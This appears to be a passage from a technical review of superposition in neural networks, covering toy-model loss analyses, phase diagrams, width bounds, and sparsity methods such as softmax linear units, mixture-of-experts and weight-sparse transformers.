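This setup gives the network more help than real training would. The loss and output ReLU both treat each feature separately, whereas a language model's loss scores only its predictions of the next token. The toy model can therefore show what happens to rare features that a layer has to preserve. A later section discusses whether real layers have to preserve such features.

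### Why a linear network never superposes

Without the ReLU, the network's output is WᵀWx + b. The squared error is then a quadratic function of the inputs, so its average depends only on their means, variances and covariances. If the features are independent and equally rare, every covariance is zero and every feature has the same variance, v = p/3 − p²/4. With the best choice of bias, the average loss is

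v × [Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ over i ≠ j of Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²]

Elhage and colleagues adapted the expression in brackets from work by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second sum is the interference, which grows as the features' directions overlap more. The probability *p* appears only in *v*, which multiplies the whole expression, so making the features rarer lowers the loss but doesn't change which *W* is best. For a similar reason, principal component analysis can't distinguish photographs from noise with the same spectrum.

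With two equally important features and one dimension, each feature's direction is a single number. If W = [1, 0], the network keeps the first feature and drops the second, and the bracket equals 1. If W = [1, −1], it represents both at full length, but the two interference terms are 1 each, so the bracket equals 2. W = [0.71, 0.71] represents both features partially and gives 1 again, the same as dropping one. If the first feature is even slightly more important, [1, 0] is better. A linear network thus never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions, and the linear networks that Elhage and colleagues trained always kept the *m* most important features.

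### What the ReLU changes

To see what the ReLU does, one can sort the inputs by how many features are active. The probability that a particular set of *k* features is active and all others are absent is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so the loss becomes

L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²L₂ + … + pⁿLₙ

where Lₖ is the total loss over all sets of *k* active features. Each further active feature brings another factor of *p*, so the first two terms dominate as *p* falls towards zero. L₀ is the loss on an empty input. The output there is just ReLU(b), so L₀ penalises positive biases and nothing else. The loss with one active feature has the same two parts as in the linear case:

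L₁ = Σᵢ E[Iᵢ(xᵢ − ReLU(|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + bᵢ))²] + Σ over i ≠ j of E[Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ)²]

Here E is the average over the values of xᵢ between 0 and 1. In the second sum, feature *j* is absent, so its output should be zero. If the two directions point more than 90 degrees apart, their overlap is negative, and the ReLU outputs exactly zero unless the bias is positive. Negative interference therefore adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active. In a linear network, an overlap of −0.8 adds as much to the loss as one of +0.8.

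The bias can remove positive interference too, but this can make the readings of active features less accurate. Suppose five features in two dimensions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with directions of length 1. If one feature has the value 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the two features on the far side read −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings. A bias of −0.31 would remove the neighbours' readings, but it would also lower the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69. Longer directions can compensate. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the neighbours read zero and the active feature reads 1, but an active feature with the value 0.5 reads only 0.28. This resembles the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes in sparse coding, except that here it comes from minimising squared error alone. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained had only a slight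 negative bias, which leaves some of the interference in place.

The one-active term dominates only if the expected number of active features, *np*, is small, which is a stronger condition than each feature being rare. With 20 features and p = 0.01, inputs with two active features are about a tenth as common as inputs with one. In the earlier example of 1,000 features with p = 0.005, only about 3% of inputs have exactly one. When several features are active, their interference adds up, and negative interference is no longer harmless because it can cancel the reading of a feature that is present. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that each feature in their trained networks often overlapped with only a few others, which makes it less likely that overlapping features are active together.

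### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows the trade-off exactly. Let both features be equally important, and compare two ways of fitting them into one dimension.

In the first case, W = [1, 0]. The network reproduces the first feature without error and always outputs the mean of the second, p/2. The loss is the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4.

In the second, W = [1, −1] and the bias is zero, so h = x₁ − x₂. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement antipodal. If only the first feature is active, h is positive, so the first output is x₁ and the second is zero, which is correct. The outputs are also correct if only the second feature is active. Errors occur only if both are active, which has probability p². If x₁ is the larger, the outputs are x₁ − x₂ and 0, so each is wrong by x₂, the smaller value. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, and there are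 two outputs, so the loss is p²/3.

When each feature is present with probability p = 0.05, dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.0160, and storing two features as an opposed pair gives 0.00083, about a nineteenth as much. At p = 0.9, dropping gives 0.0975 and the pair gives 0.27. The losses are equal at p = 4/7, so by this comparison two features can share a dimension with a lower loss even when each is present in half of all inputs.

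Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, derive the same comparison for any distribution of feature values. The gain from representing one more feature is roughly proportional to *p*, while the penalty for pairing it with another is proportional to the probability that both are active, which is *p*² for independent features. For small enough *p*, the gain is always larger.

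The less important the second feature is, the lower p must be for the opposed pair to beat dropping that feature. If errors in the second feature count *r* times as much as errors in the first, with *r* at most 1, the opposed pair is better when p is below 4r/(2 + 5r). This threshold is 4/7 when the features are equally important and 0.16 when the second is a tenth as important.

Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off by training networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and *p* from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram has three regions. The network ignores the second feature in one, stores the two features as an opposed pair in another, and uses its only dimension for the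 second feature in the third. A diagram calculated from the exact losses of these three solutions looked similar. Its boundaries are sharp because the losses of two separate solutions cross there. At a boundary, the best weights jump from one solution to the other, while the lowest loss is continuous and only its slope changes abruptly.

The calculation compares only solutions that someone has written down, so the true minimum can lie elsewhere. Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, in a comment published with the paper. He found another minimum when the features are common and both are important. In this "confused feature" regime, as he called it, both weights are close to 0.71 and each output is the average of the two features. Without a bias, dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3, and averaging lowers this by p²/4. With a bias, the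 two losses are equal. McGrath also found that the best weights can change smoothly with *p*, which blurs part of the boundary, and that some settings have two minima. Near a boundary, the better minimum can be harder to reach in training. So 4/7 is the point where two particular solutions have equal loss, and trained networks need not switch exactly there.

### Features that occur together, or never do

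So far the two features have been independent. If they are not, what matters is the probability *q* that both are active on the same input. With equal importance, the opposed pair then costs q/3, and the shared direction [0.71, 0.71] costs p/3 − q/4. Dropping a feature still costs p/3 − p²/4. For p = 0.05, the losses are:

| Two features, each with p = 0.05 | Drop one | Opposed directions | One shared direction |
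|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (q = 0.0025) | 0.0160 | 0.0008 | 0.0160 |
| Always active together (q = 0.05) | 0.0160 | 0.0167 | 0.0042 |
| Never active together (q = 0) | 0.0160 | 0 | 0.0167 |

Both features are equally rare in all three rows, but the best arrangement changes. Two features that always occur together gain nothing from opposed directions, because they always interfere. The best of the three options for them is a single direction representing their average. Two features that never occur together can share a dimension with no loss.

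Larger experiments support this. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on correlated sets of features, which all appeared or disappeared together, and anticorrelated sets, in which only one feature could be active at a time. Networks with enough dimensions gave correlated features directions at right angles. Networks with fewer dimensions placed them side by side, so that the interference was positive. Anticorrelated features tended to get opposed directions. In one experiment with three correlated pairs of features, the six directions formed a hexagon when the features were rare, with the members of each pair next to each other. As *p* rose, each pair merged into a single direction, its principal component, and in the densest case the solution matched that of principal component analysis.

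Once two features have merged, the layer has only one direction for the pair, so no method of searching its activations can recover them separately. Correlations can also help, as in a larger network with two sets of correlated features, where the directions within each set were nearly at right angles even though the network as a whole was in superposition. On inputs that involve only one set, the layer therefore behaves almost as if it had no superposition.

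### Larger toy models

In networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues gave each feature 0.7 times the importance of the one before it, so the last counted about a thousandth as much as the first. At *p* = 1, the ReLU network behaved like the linear one and kept only the five most important features. As *p* fell, it represented more features. The less important ones shared dimensions first, in opposed pairs, while the most important kept their own. At the lowest values of *p*, all the features overlapped, and positive interference and negative biases appeared. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept two features when they were dense, four as opposed pairs at *p* = 0.2, and all five as a pentagon at *p* = 0.1.

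They then made all the features equally important and used 400 features with 30 dimensions. Since the squared length of Wᵢ is about 1 for a represented feature and 0 for an ignored one, the sum of the squared lengths roughly counts the features the network represents. Dividing *m* by this sum gives the number of dimensions per feature. As the features became rarer, this number stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of *p* instead of falling smoothly. The plateau at 1/2 corresponds to opposed pairs.

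The average hides differences between features, so Elhage and colleagues also defined the dimensionality of a single feature:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² ÷ Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. For an opposed pair of length 1, the denominator is 1 + 1, so D is 1/2. Each corner of a pentagon gets 1 ÷ 2.5, or 2/5, because five features share two dimensions. The trained features clustered at such fractions, including 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle and 3/8 for an eight-cornered solid called a square antiprism. These shapes also solve a version of the Thomson problem, which asks how points that repel each other will spread over a sphere. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this neat geometry was partly peculiar to their model. They expected superposition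 itself to be more general.

Dimensions are thus a limited resource that features compete for. Fred Zhang related Dᵢ to the leverage score, a quantity from matrix approximation whose sum over all features equals the number of dimensions. The two are nearly equal when the directions are well spread out. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis and colleagues treated the sharing as an optimisation under a fixed budget, in which features receive capacity according to their importance. According to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025), this allocation can explain which features end up sharing neurons. Scherlis and colleagues also reproduced the phase diagrams of Elhage and colleagues and found that they look quite different with other activation functions, so the boundaries between phases depend on the network's nonlinearity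 as well as on the data.

Networks can also compute with features in superposition. To compute the absolute value of one feature exactly, a network needs two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, which could now be negative. When the features were dense, each neuron served only one, but when they were rare enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons, with some error. But according to Shi and colleagues, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network of fixed depth that can compute every task in the family needs a wider layer than one that only stores the answers.

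### How wide the layer has to be

Interference can be estimated for the earlier example of 1,000 features in 100 units. If the features' directions are random and have length 1, the overlap between two of them is typically about 0.1, positive or negative. When five features are active, each with the value 1, their overlaps typically add up to an error of about 0.22 in the reading of an absent feature. With a cutoff of 0.5, about one absent feature in 80 is wrongly detected. Since 995 features are absent, this gives about a dozen false detections per input, more than the number of features present. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 reduces this to about one false detection, but the network then misses about one active feature in 15.

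A better decoder would consider all the features together, as the inner loop of sparse coding does, whereas the toy model reads each feature independently. Compressed sensing, the mathematical study of how to recover a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than it has entries, gives a limit that applies to any decoder of either kind. To recover every list of *n* values with at most *k* nonzero ones, the number of measurements must be at least

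m ≥ C · k · ln(n/k)

for some constant *C*. To apply this to their model, Elhage and colleagues assumed that *W* roughly preserves the lengths of sparse lists and that the network rebuilds every sparse input accurately. Keeping the *k* largest outputs and then solving for the exact values would turn such a network into a compressed-sensing algorithm, so the known limit for those algorithms also applies to the network.

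The formula might seem to allow a number of features exponential in *m*, since *n* appears only inside a logarithm. It does allow this if the number of active features stays fixed as *n* grows. But if each feature is active with probability *p*, then *k* is about *pn* and grows with *n*. The bound becomes

m ≥ C · n · p · ln(1/p)

so the number of features can grow only in proportion to the width. If *C* were 1, a layer could hold at most about 7 features per dimension at p = 0.05, 38 at p = 0.005 and 260 at p = 0.0005. The actual constant is unknown, and the toy model's decoder may fall well short of the limit, but the numbers show how strongly the capacity depends on rarity. Shi and colleagues add that a single linear map that reads back every combination of *k* active features needs a width nearly proportional to k². In the case of two features in one dimension, they note, every linear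 decoder leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, while the ReLU decoder's unexplained share vanishes as the features become rarer.

The bound gives the width below which accurate recovery is impossible. Guo and colleagues studied what trained networks do as the width grows. They used 10,000 features, all equally important and equally rare, with an average of 50 active per input. In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions close to zero, which they call partial representation. Since the features are interchangeable in the data, only the random start and the random training samples can determine which ones the network drops. As the width grew, the first group expanded until it contained every feature, which they call full representation. Both regimes involve superposition, because the networks always represented more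 features than they had dimensions.

The change occurs at a critical width that grows roughly as

m* ~ E · ln(n/E)

where *E* is the average number of active features. For their distribution of values, the leading term of their approximation gives m* = 50 × ln(200), or about 265. This has the same form as the compressed-sensing bound, but it comes from weighing costs. The cost of dropping a feature doesn't depend on the width, while the interference from representing it falls as the width grows. Representing one more feature also adds noise to the readings of all the others, so the last feature gains its direction only at about twice the width where representing and dropping it would cost the same.

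Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features. The loss there grows in proportion to *E* and depends only weakly on the width. Well above the critical width, it is nearly proportional to E²/m. Unequal frequencies raise the critical width, because the network represents the rarest features last, but they also lower the loss, because frequent features get a larger share of the dimensions. Among equally important features, extreme rarity can make a feature less likely to be represented. Sharing dimensions adds little loss when features are rare, but ignoring a feature that almost never occurs also adds little loss.

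Guo and colleagues derived these results from an approximation that treats the interference as Gaussian and checked them against trained toy models. They considered only a restricted form of correlation, and they don't know whether the results extend to other architectures and losses.

### The same data with different training

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) reports that weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step, can change the amount of superposition while the data stay fixed. The experiments also used negative weight decay, which pushes the length of each feature's vector towards 1. The toy model had *n* = 1,000 features, whose frequencies fell with rank, and *m* = 10 to 100 dimensions. With strong decay, the share of features with a length above 1/2 was close to *m/n*, the share that would fit without overlap. With weak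 or negative decay, nearly all the features had a length above 1/2. At the same width, the networks with more superposition also had a lower loss, so strong decay kept the others at a worse solution for the data. Weight decay can also lead to sparse units, a different effect that a later section covers.

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why larger language models have lower losses. When many more than m directions are spread as evenly as possible in m dimensions, their overlaps are about 1/√m in size, so the squared error from interference falls as 1/m. In the toy model, the loss followed this rule under strong superposition for a wide range of feature frequencies. Under weak superposition, the loss came mostly from ignored features, and how it fell depended on how the frequencies were distributed.

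They then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with up to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature, and took the feature's direction from the token's row in the matrix that turns the final activations into token predictions. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. They concluded that language models are in strong superposition.

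For token vectors this is well supported. With more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, the vectors must overlap unless many are near zero. But the result is weaker evidence about how rare features share a hidden layer. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so the overlaps don't show that training produced any particular arrangement. Only one token comes next at each position, so tokens are close to the easy case of features that never occur together. The analysis didn't cover features such as topics or grammatical roles in the middle layers. Liu and colleagues suggested that the usual loss for next-token prediction may favour strong superposition, but they left open why it occurs in language models without any special weight decay.

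### When feature sparsity is necessary and when it is sufficient

In the toy model, independent features share dimensions only if they are active infrequently enough. When every feature was always active, the trained networks represented no more features than they had dimensions. Bereska and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on algorithmic tasks. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to a layer and computed an effective number of features from how the autoencoder's total activity was spread over its elements. That number didn't exceed the number of neurons, even when they compressed the networks, and they suggest the likely cause is a lack of sparsity in the inputs. This evidence is indirect because the count depends on an autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty, although the measure correlated at 0.94 with the known amount of superposition in toy models.

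Features that aren't independent can share a dimension without being rare. Two features that are each present in half of all inputs but never together can share one dimension without error, whereas dropping one of them would give an error of 0.104. One could also describe this pair as a single variable that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, in which case there is no superposition. Whether the pair is in superposition therefore depends on which properties count as features, as does feature sparsity itself.

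Guo and colleagues compare the benefits and drawbacks of superposition and show that feature sparsity is sufficient for some superposition at the lowest loss if the features are independent and equally important, outnumber the dimensions, and pass through a ReLU on output. Representing every feature also requires enough width. Sparsity doesn't guarantee superposition if the decoder is linear or the features always occur together. An L1 penalty on the hidden activations can also remove superposition from the toy model, though it raises the loss, and strong weight decay can keep superposition close to its minimum.

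Features with overlapping directions aren't necessarily rare. In the confused regime that McGrath found, two common features have nearly the same direction, and the network can't distinguish them. Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition excludes this case because it requires both overlapping directions and a decoder that can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Applying this test to a language model would require knowing the true values of its features, which dictionary learning tries to estimate.

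## Networks whose own units or weights are made sparse

Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from the toy model, at the cost of a higher loss, by adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations to the original loss *L*:

L + λ Σₖ |hₖ|

where hₖ is the activation of unit *k*. They interpret the penalty's effect as removing the features whose importance falls below a threshold, especially those whose directions don't line up with single units.

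### Which features the penalty removes

A calculation with one rare feature shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose the feature has its own unit, with weight *w* and no bias. When the feature has the value *x*, the unit's activation is *wx* and the output is *w*²*x*. Averaged over the values of *x* when the feature is present, the error is I(1 − w²)²/3 and the penalty is λw/2. Dropping the feature gives an error of I/3 and no penalty. Representing the feature can lower the total only if its importance *I* is above about 1.4λ. With I = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best weight is 0.96 and the output is 92% of the true value, the same kind of shrinkage as in sparse coding. With λ = 0.8, the best weight is zero.

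The probability *p* doesn't appear in this threshold, because a feature adds to the error and to the penalty only on inputs that contain it. The penalty makes the network drop any feature below the threshold, however rare, even though storing one more rare feature would otherwise add little error.

The penalty also depends on a feature's direction. A direction of length 1 has an L1 norm of 1 if it lies along one unit's axis, but 10 if it spreads evenly over 100 units, which makes the threshold ten times higher. In the earlier example of 1,000 features with random directions in 100 units, an input with five features produces activations whose absolute values sum to about 18. If each feature had its own unit, the sum would be 5. The penalty is more than three times as large for the shared code, even though the features are equally sparse.

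An opposed pair is an exception because two features that point in opposite directions along one unit's axis each have an L1 norm of 1, as they would with separate units. If they are rare and equally important, the penalty removes both at roughly the same strength. Superposition probably disappears from the toy model mainly because the network drops the less important features, which are the first to share dimensions.

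A weak penalty should do little harm. At the minimum of the original loss, a small change in the amount of superposition barely changes the loss, so Elhage and colleagues expected that one could remove at least a little superposition without raising the loss much. In the calculation above, λ = 0.2 adds only 0.6% as much error as dropping the feature would.

### Softmax linear units

Much the same team had already tried to make full language models use sparser activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, worked with transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feedforward layers of neurons. They replaced the activation function of the feedforward neurons with

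SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest entries getting most of the total. SoLU multiplies each activation by its share, so large activations suppress small ones. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature of this size is therefore almost unchanged if it lies along one neuron's axis, but loses three quarters of its length if it is spread evenly over four neurons.

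With this change alone, the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, and the loss became about the same as the baseline's. In models of up to 50 billion parameters, the difference in loss was equivalent to changing the model's size by at most about 5%.

To measure interpretability, members of the team looked at text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and judged whether a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

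However, the LayerNorm may have restored some features in a form that is hard to see. SoLU shrinks a pattern that is spread over many neurons, but the LayerNorm enlarges it again when no single neuron dominates. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The test was informal and not blinded, but it agrees with the performance results, in which the loss rose when SoLU suppressed spread-out patterns and recovered when the LayerNorm restored them. Elhage and colleagues considered this circumstantial evidence for superposition.

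They later became more pessimistic about the interpretability measure, because a neuron with a clear meaning when strongly active can have several meanings when weakly active. Their next attempt, *Towards Monosemanticity*, examined the full range of activations and fitted a dictionary after training, an approach a later section covers.

### The same loss with sparse or mixed units

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) asked whether a network must lose accuracy to have monosemantic neurons, which each respond to a single feature. Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated features. The network had to recover 512 features from 64 numbers, a fixed random mixture of those features, using a layer of ReLU neurons. Each feature was present in one input in 64, so inputs contained eight features on average.

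In networks with 1,024 neurons, the final loss was the same at different learning rates (the size of each training step), but the number of monosemantic neurons differed greatly. In the network with the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two. In the networks with low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. The data and the loss therefore didn't determine how many features each neuron responded to.

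The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which kept them at zero when other features caused weak interference. To encourage such neurons, Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases near −1. At first no neuron was active and the network couldn't learn, so they applied weight decay to the biases alone, which moved them towards zero until some neurons became active. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so the final network minimised only the original loss. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate. An L1 penalty on the activations gave similar monosemanticity at best, and hurt performance when it was too strong.

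A small group of polysemantic neurons remained, about as many as the 64 input dimensions. The method also depended on feature sparsity. Monosemantic neurons became rarer as the average number of features per input approached 64, and almost none were left at 128.

These results are compatible with the drawback of the L1 penalty in the earlier toy model, because that network had fewer dimensions than features, while this one had twice as many neurons as features. A language model may have far more features than neurons, in which case giving each feature its own neuron would require a much wider layer.

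### Counting neurons or counting activity

An ordinary network computes every neuron on every input, even if the result is zero, so most of the computation for a rare feature's neuron is wasted. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know about people with modest public profiles, including some of the toy-model paper's authors, who presumably appear in fewer than one token in a million. A neuron reserved for one such person would output zero nearly all the time.

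The best code depends on whether it matters more to limit the total number of neurons or the number active at once. In the example of 1,000 features in 100 units, a code with one neuron per feature needs ten times as many neurons as the shared code, but only a tenth as many are active at once, or a twentieth if the shared neurons have no ReLU.

Elhage and colleagues argue that superposition is unlikely to be the best solution if a network is limited only by how many neurons are active. Splitting a polysemantic neuron into a separate neuron for each feature would increase the number of active neurons only on inputs where the features occur together, and on those inputs the features would have interfered with each other in the shared neuron anyway. Their preliminary calculations of how much each unit of activity lowers the loss supported this, although superposition approached the performance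 of separate dimensions in the limit.

Brains may be closer to networks whose units are made sparse, because firing uses energy, and neuroscientists often hypothesise that this favours neurons dedicated to particular features. If energy use is proportional to firing rate, the total energy is an L1 penalty on the rates. A signal spread evenly over 100 neurons then takes ten times as much energy as a signal with the same L2 norm in one neuron. If energy use rose with the square of the rate, the two would use the same energy and the argument would fail. Elhage and colleagues note that experiments seem to support a proportional or slower rise. But the argument counts only the energy of firing, so if silent neurons also use energy, a large population of seldom-used neurons loses part of its advantage.

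Another hypothesis from neuroscience is that a brain area may compute with a sparse code, then compress it to send it to a distant area along a small number of axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals. A dense shared code needs fewer axons, which are limited in number on this route as dimensions are in the toy model.

### Mixture-of-experts networks

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) network avoids some of the computation spent on idle neurons. It divides a layer into blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Neurons that deal with German, for instance, need not run on French text. The network can therefore have more neurons for a similar amount of computation, provided that neurons used together are in the same blocks. Elhage and colleagues argued that superposition exploits the gap between how often neurons are active and how often features occur. They expected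 MoE models to have less superposition because MoE exploits the same gap.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this prediction by splitting the toy model into experts, each with its own directions and biases. They used 100 equally important features and compared a dense network of 20 dimensions with three MoE networks that also had 20 dimensions in total:

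- four experts of five dimensions, with one running on each input
- ten experts of two dimensions, with two running
- twenty experts of one dimension, with five running

The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts grew. The sharp boundaries that dense networks show in phase diagrams also became more gradual.

Part of the decline in features per dimension may come from the formula, which takes a weighted average over experts and divides it by the number that run. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the weights both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average share of the output. These agree when one expert runs, but the shares always add up to 1, so if the calculation used them, the score with five experts running would be five times too low.

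The dense network also had a lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The abstract suggests that MoE models may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance", but these losses don't fully support the claim about performance. However, the comparison puts the MoE networks at a disadvantage, because they used only four or five of their 20 dimensions on each input.

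A smaller experiment shows how routing can replace superposition. With two features and three one-dimensional experts, the best network used one expert when only the first feature was present, another when only the second was, and the third when both were. Its loss was 0.025, compared with 0.08 for a network that sent every input to the same expert. In principle, a network could avoid superposition by giving every combination of features its own expert, but with 100 features and five active at a time, that would take about 75 million experts.

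There is now some evidence from real language models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) used probing experiments, which test how well activations predict particular concepts, and found that neurons in MoE models were significantly less polysemantic than those in dense models. The paper associates this difference with sparse routing, which agrees with the prediction, but dense and MoE models can differ in other ways too. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) used routing deliberately for interpretability, proposing an MoE layer designed to be both wide and sparsely active.

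### Transformers with few connections

Researchers can also make the weights sparse, so that a wider layer doesn't need more connections. Jermyn and colleagues fixed a random pattern of connections before training, but the loss rose so much that dense layers did better for the same amount of computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead determined the connections during training. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they reduced the number of weights they kept. In their sparsest models, which they trained on Python code, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where a component read or wrote information.

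Sparse weights discourage superposition because a feature spread over many units needs many weights. If each of the 1,000 features in the earlier example gets one weight, a layer of 100 units must still serve ten features per unit, but a layer of 1,000 units can give each feature its own unit with the same number of weights. Gao and colleagues similarly made their models wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, which improved both the loss and their measure of interpretability.

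They measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could do it with every other unit fixed at its average activation. The resulting circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on the training data. Removing a circuit's units and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance.

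The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, copies the type of mark to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, including in dense models of similar ability.

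This is stronger evidence than a judgement about what a neuron seems to respond to, because Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict a failure they hadn't yet seen. But the tasks were simple, and they chose the three circuits they studied closely because those circuits seemed simple. Some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions, especially in the more complex tasks.

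Weight sparsity also made the units' activity sparser. Kurtosis increased with weight sparsity in the residual stream, the running list of activations that every layer reads and adds to, although Gao and colleagues put no direct limit on activity there. They also found that limiting activations improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size up to a point, then worsened it.

Gao and colleagues' sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. They thought such models were unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's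 activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other type. These results are preliminary, but they suggest a use for sparse models that are too inefficient to replace dense ones.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined individual weights in a weight-sparse model trained on code, a pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be explained one at a time, unlike those in dense models. Its figure for all parameters is higher because it includes the zeros, which are trivially interpretable, so the result for nonzero weights is more informative.

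### The price in performance

| Method | What it makes sparse | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty in the toy model | Activations | Higher error; less important features lost |
| Softmax linear units | Activations, approximately | Like a model 30–50% smaller; almost none after adding LayerNorm, which may restore hidden features |
| Negative starting biases | Activations, through the choice of solution | None with more neurons than features; slight with somewhat fewer |
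| Mixture of experts | Which blocks run | Loss higher by about 0.03–0.08 in the toy comparison |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Weights, and activations mildly | 100–1,000 times the computation for similar ability |

These drawbacks can't be ranked, because each comparison holds something different constant. Experiments with softmax linear units compared models of the same size, the MoE experiment matched the total number of dimensions, and Gao and colleagues compared the computation needed for similar ability.

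The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the question of whether designers should encourage monosemantic neurons as unsettled. It cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity was associated with greater capacity. The number of neurons may explain some of this disagreement. When Jermyn and colleagues varied only the width of their layer, the more monosemantic networks did as well as the others with 16 to 128 neurons, slightly worse with 256 to 512, and better when neurons outnumbered the 512 features.

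## How activations can inherit sparse features from the data

In the toy models, Elhage and colleagues generated the sparse features themselves and trained the network to rebuild each one. A language model receives only text and a loss that scores its predictions of the next token, without any penalty on the activity of its units. The main reason to expect sparse structure in its activations anyway is an argument in four steps:

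1. Many variables produce the data, and each of them is rarely active.
2. The task rewards a network for knowing the values of these variables.
3. The network carries them roughly linearly, with a direction for each.
4. Its activations are therefore h = Wx, where *x* is sparse and *h* is dense.

On this account, the sparsity originates in the text, and the network's activations inherit it. If *x* has more entries than *h*, the directions must also overlap, but the argument does not require overlap. The conclusion follows from the first three claims, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

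### Rare words, names and topics

Token counts give the clearest evidence of rarity. Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1, as Shi and colleagues report, so the tenth most common token appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. If 50,000 tokens followed this law exactly, the most common would fill 8.8% of positions, only eight would fill more than 1% each, and the 10,000th would appear about once in 114,000 positions. So nearly all features of the form "this is token number 10,000" are rare. But they are an easy case, because the network receives each token's identity as input.

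Properties that a network has to infer are harder to count. For these, Elhage and colleagues relied on everyday observation, giving the example of people who presumably each appear in fewer than one token in a million. Such people can still appear often enough for a network to learn about them. In a training set of a trillion tokens, a person who accounts for one token in ten million would appear 100,000 times. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption about images, since any one image contains only a small part of all possible objects.

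How rare a topic is depends on the sample. If one document in 100 is in French, the feature "the text is in French" has p = 0.01 over the whole corpus, but it is active at every token of a French document. In activations collected only from French newspapers, it would always be active. Other features, such as "this token is a noun", are common in almost any text. The argument therefore requires only that many useful features are rare, not that all of them are.

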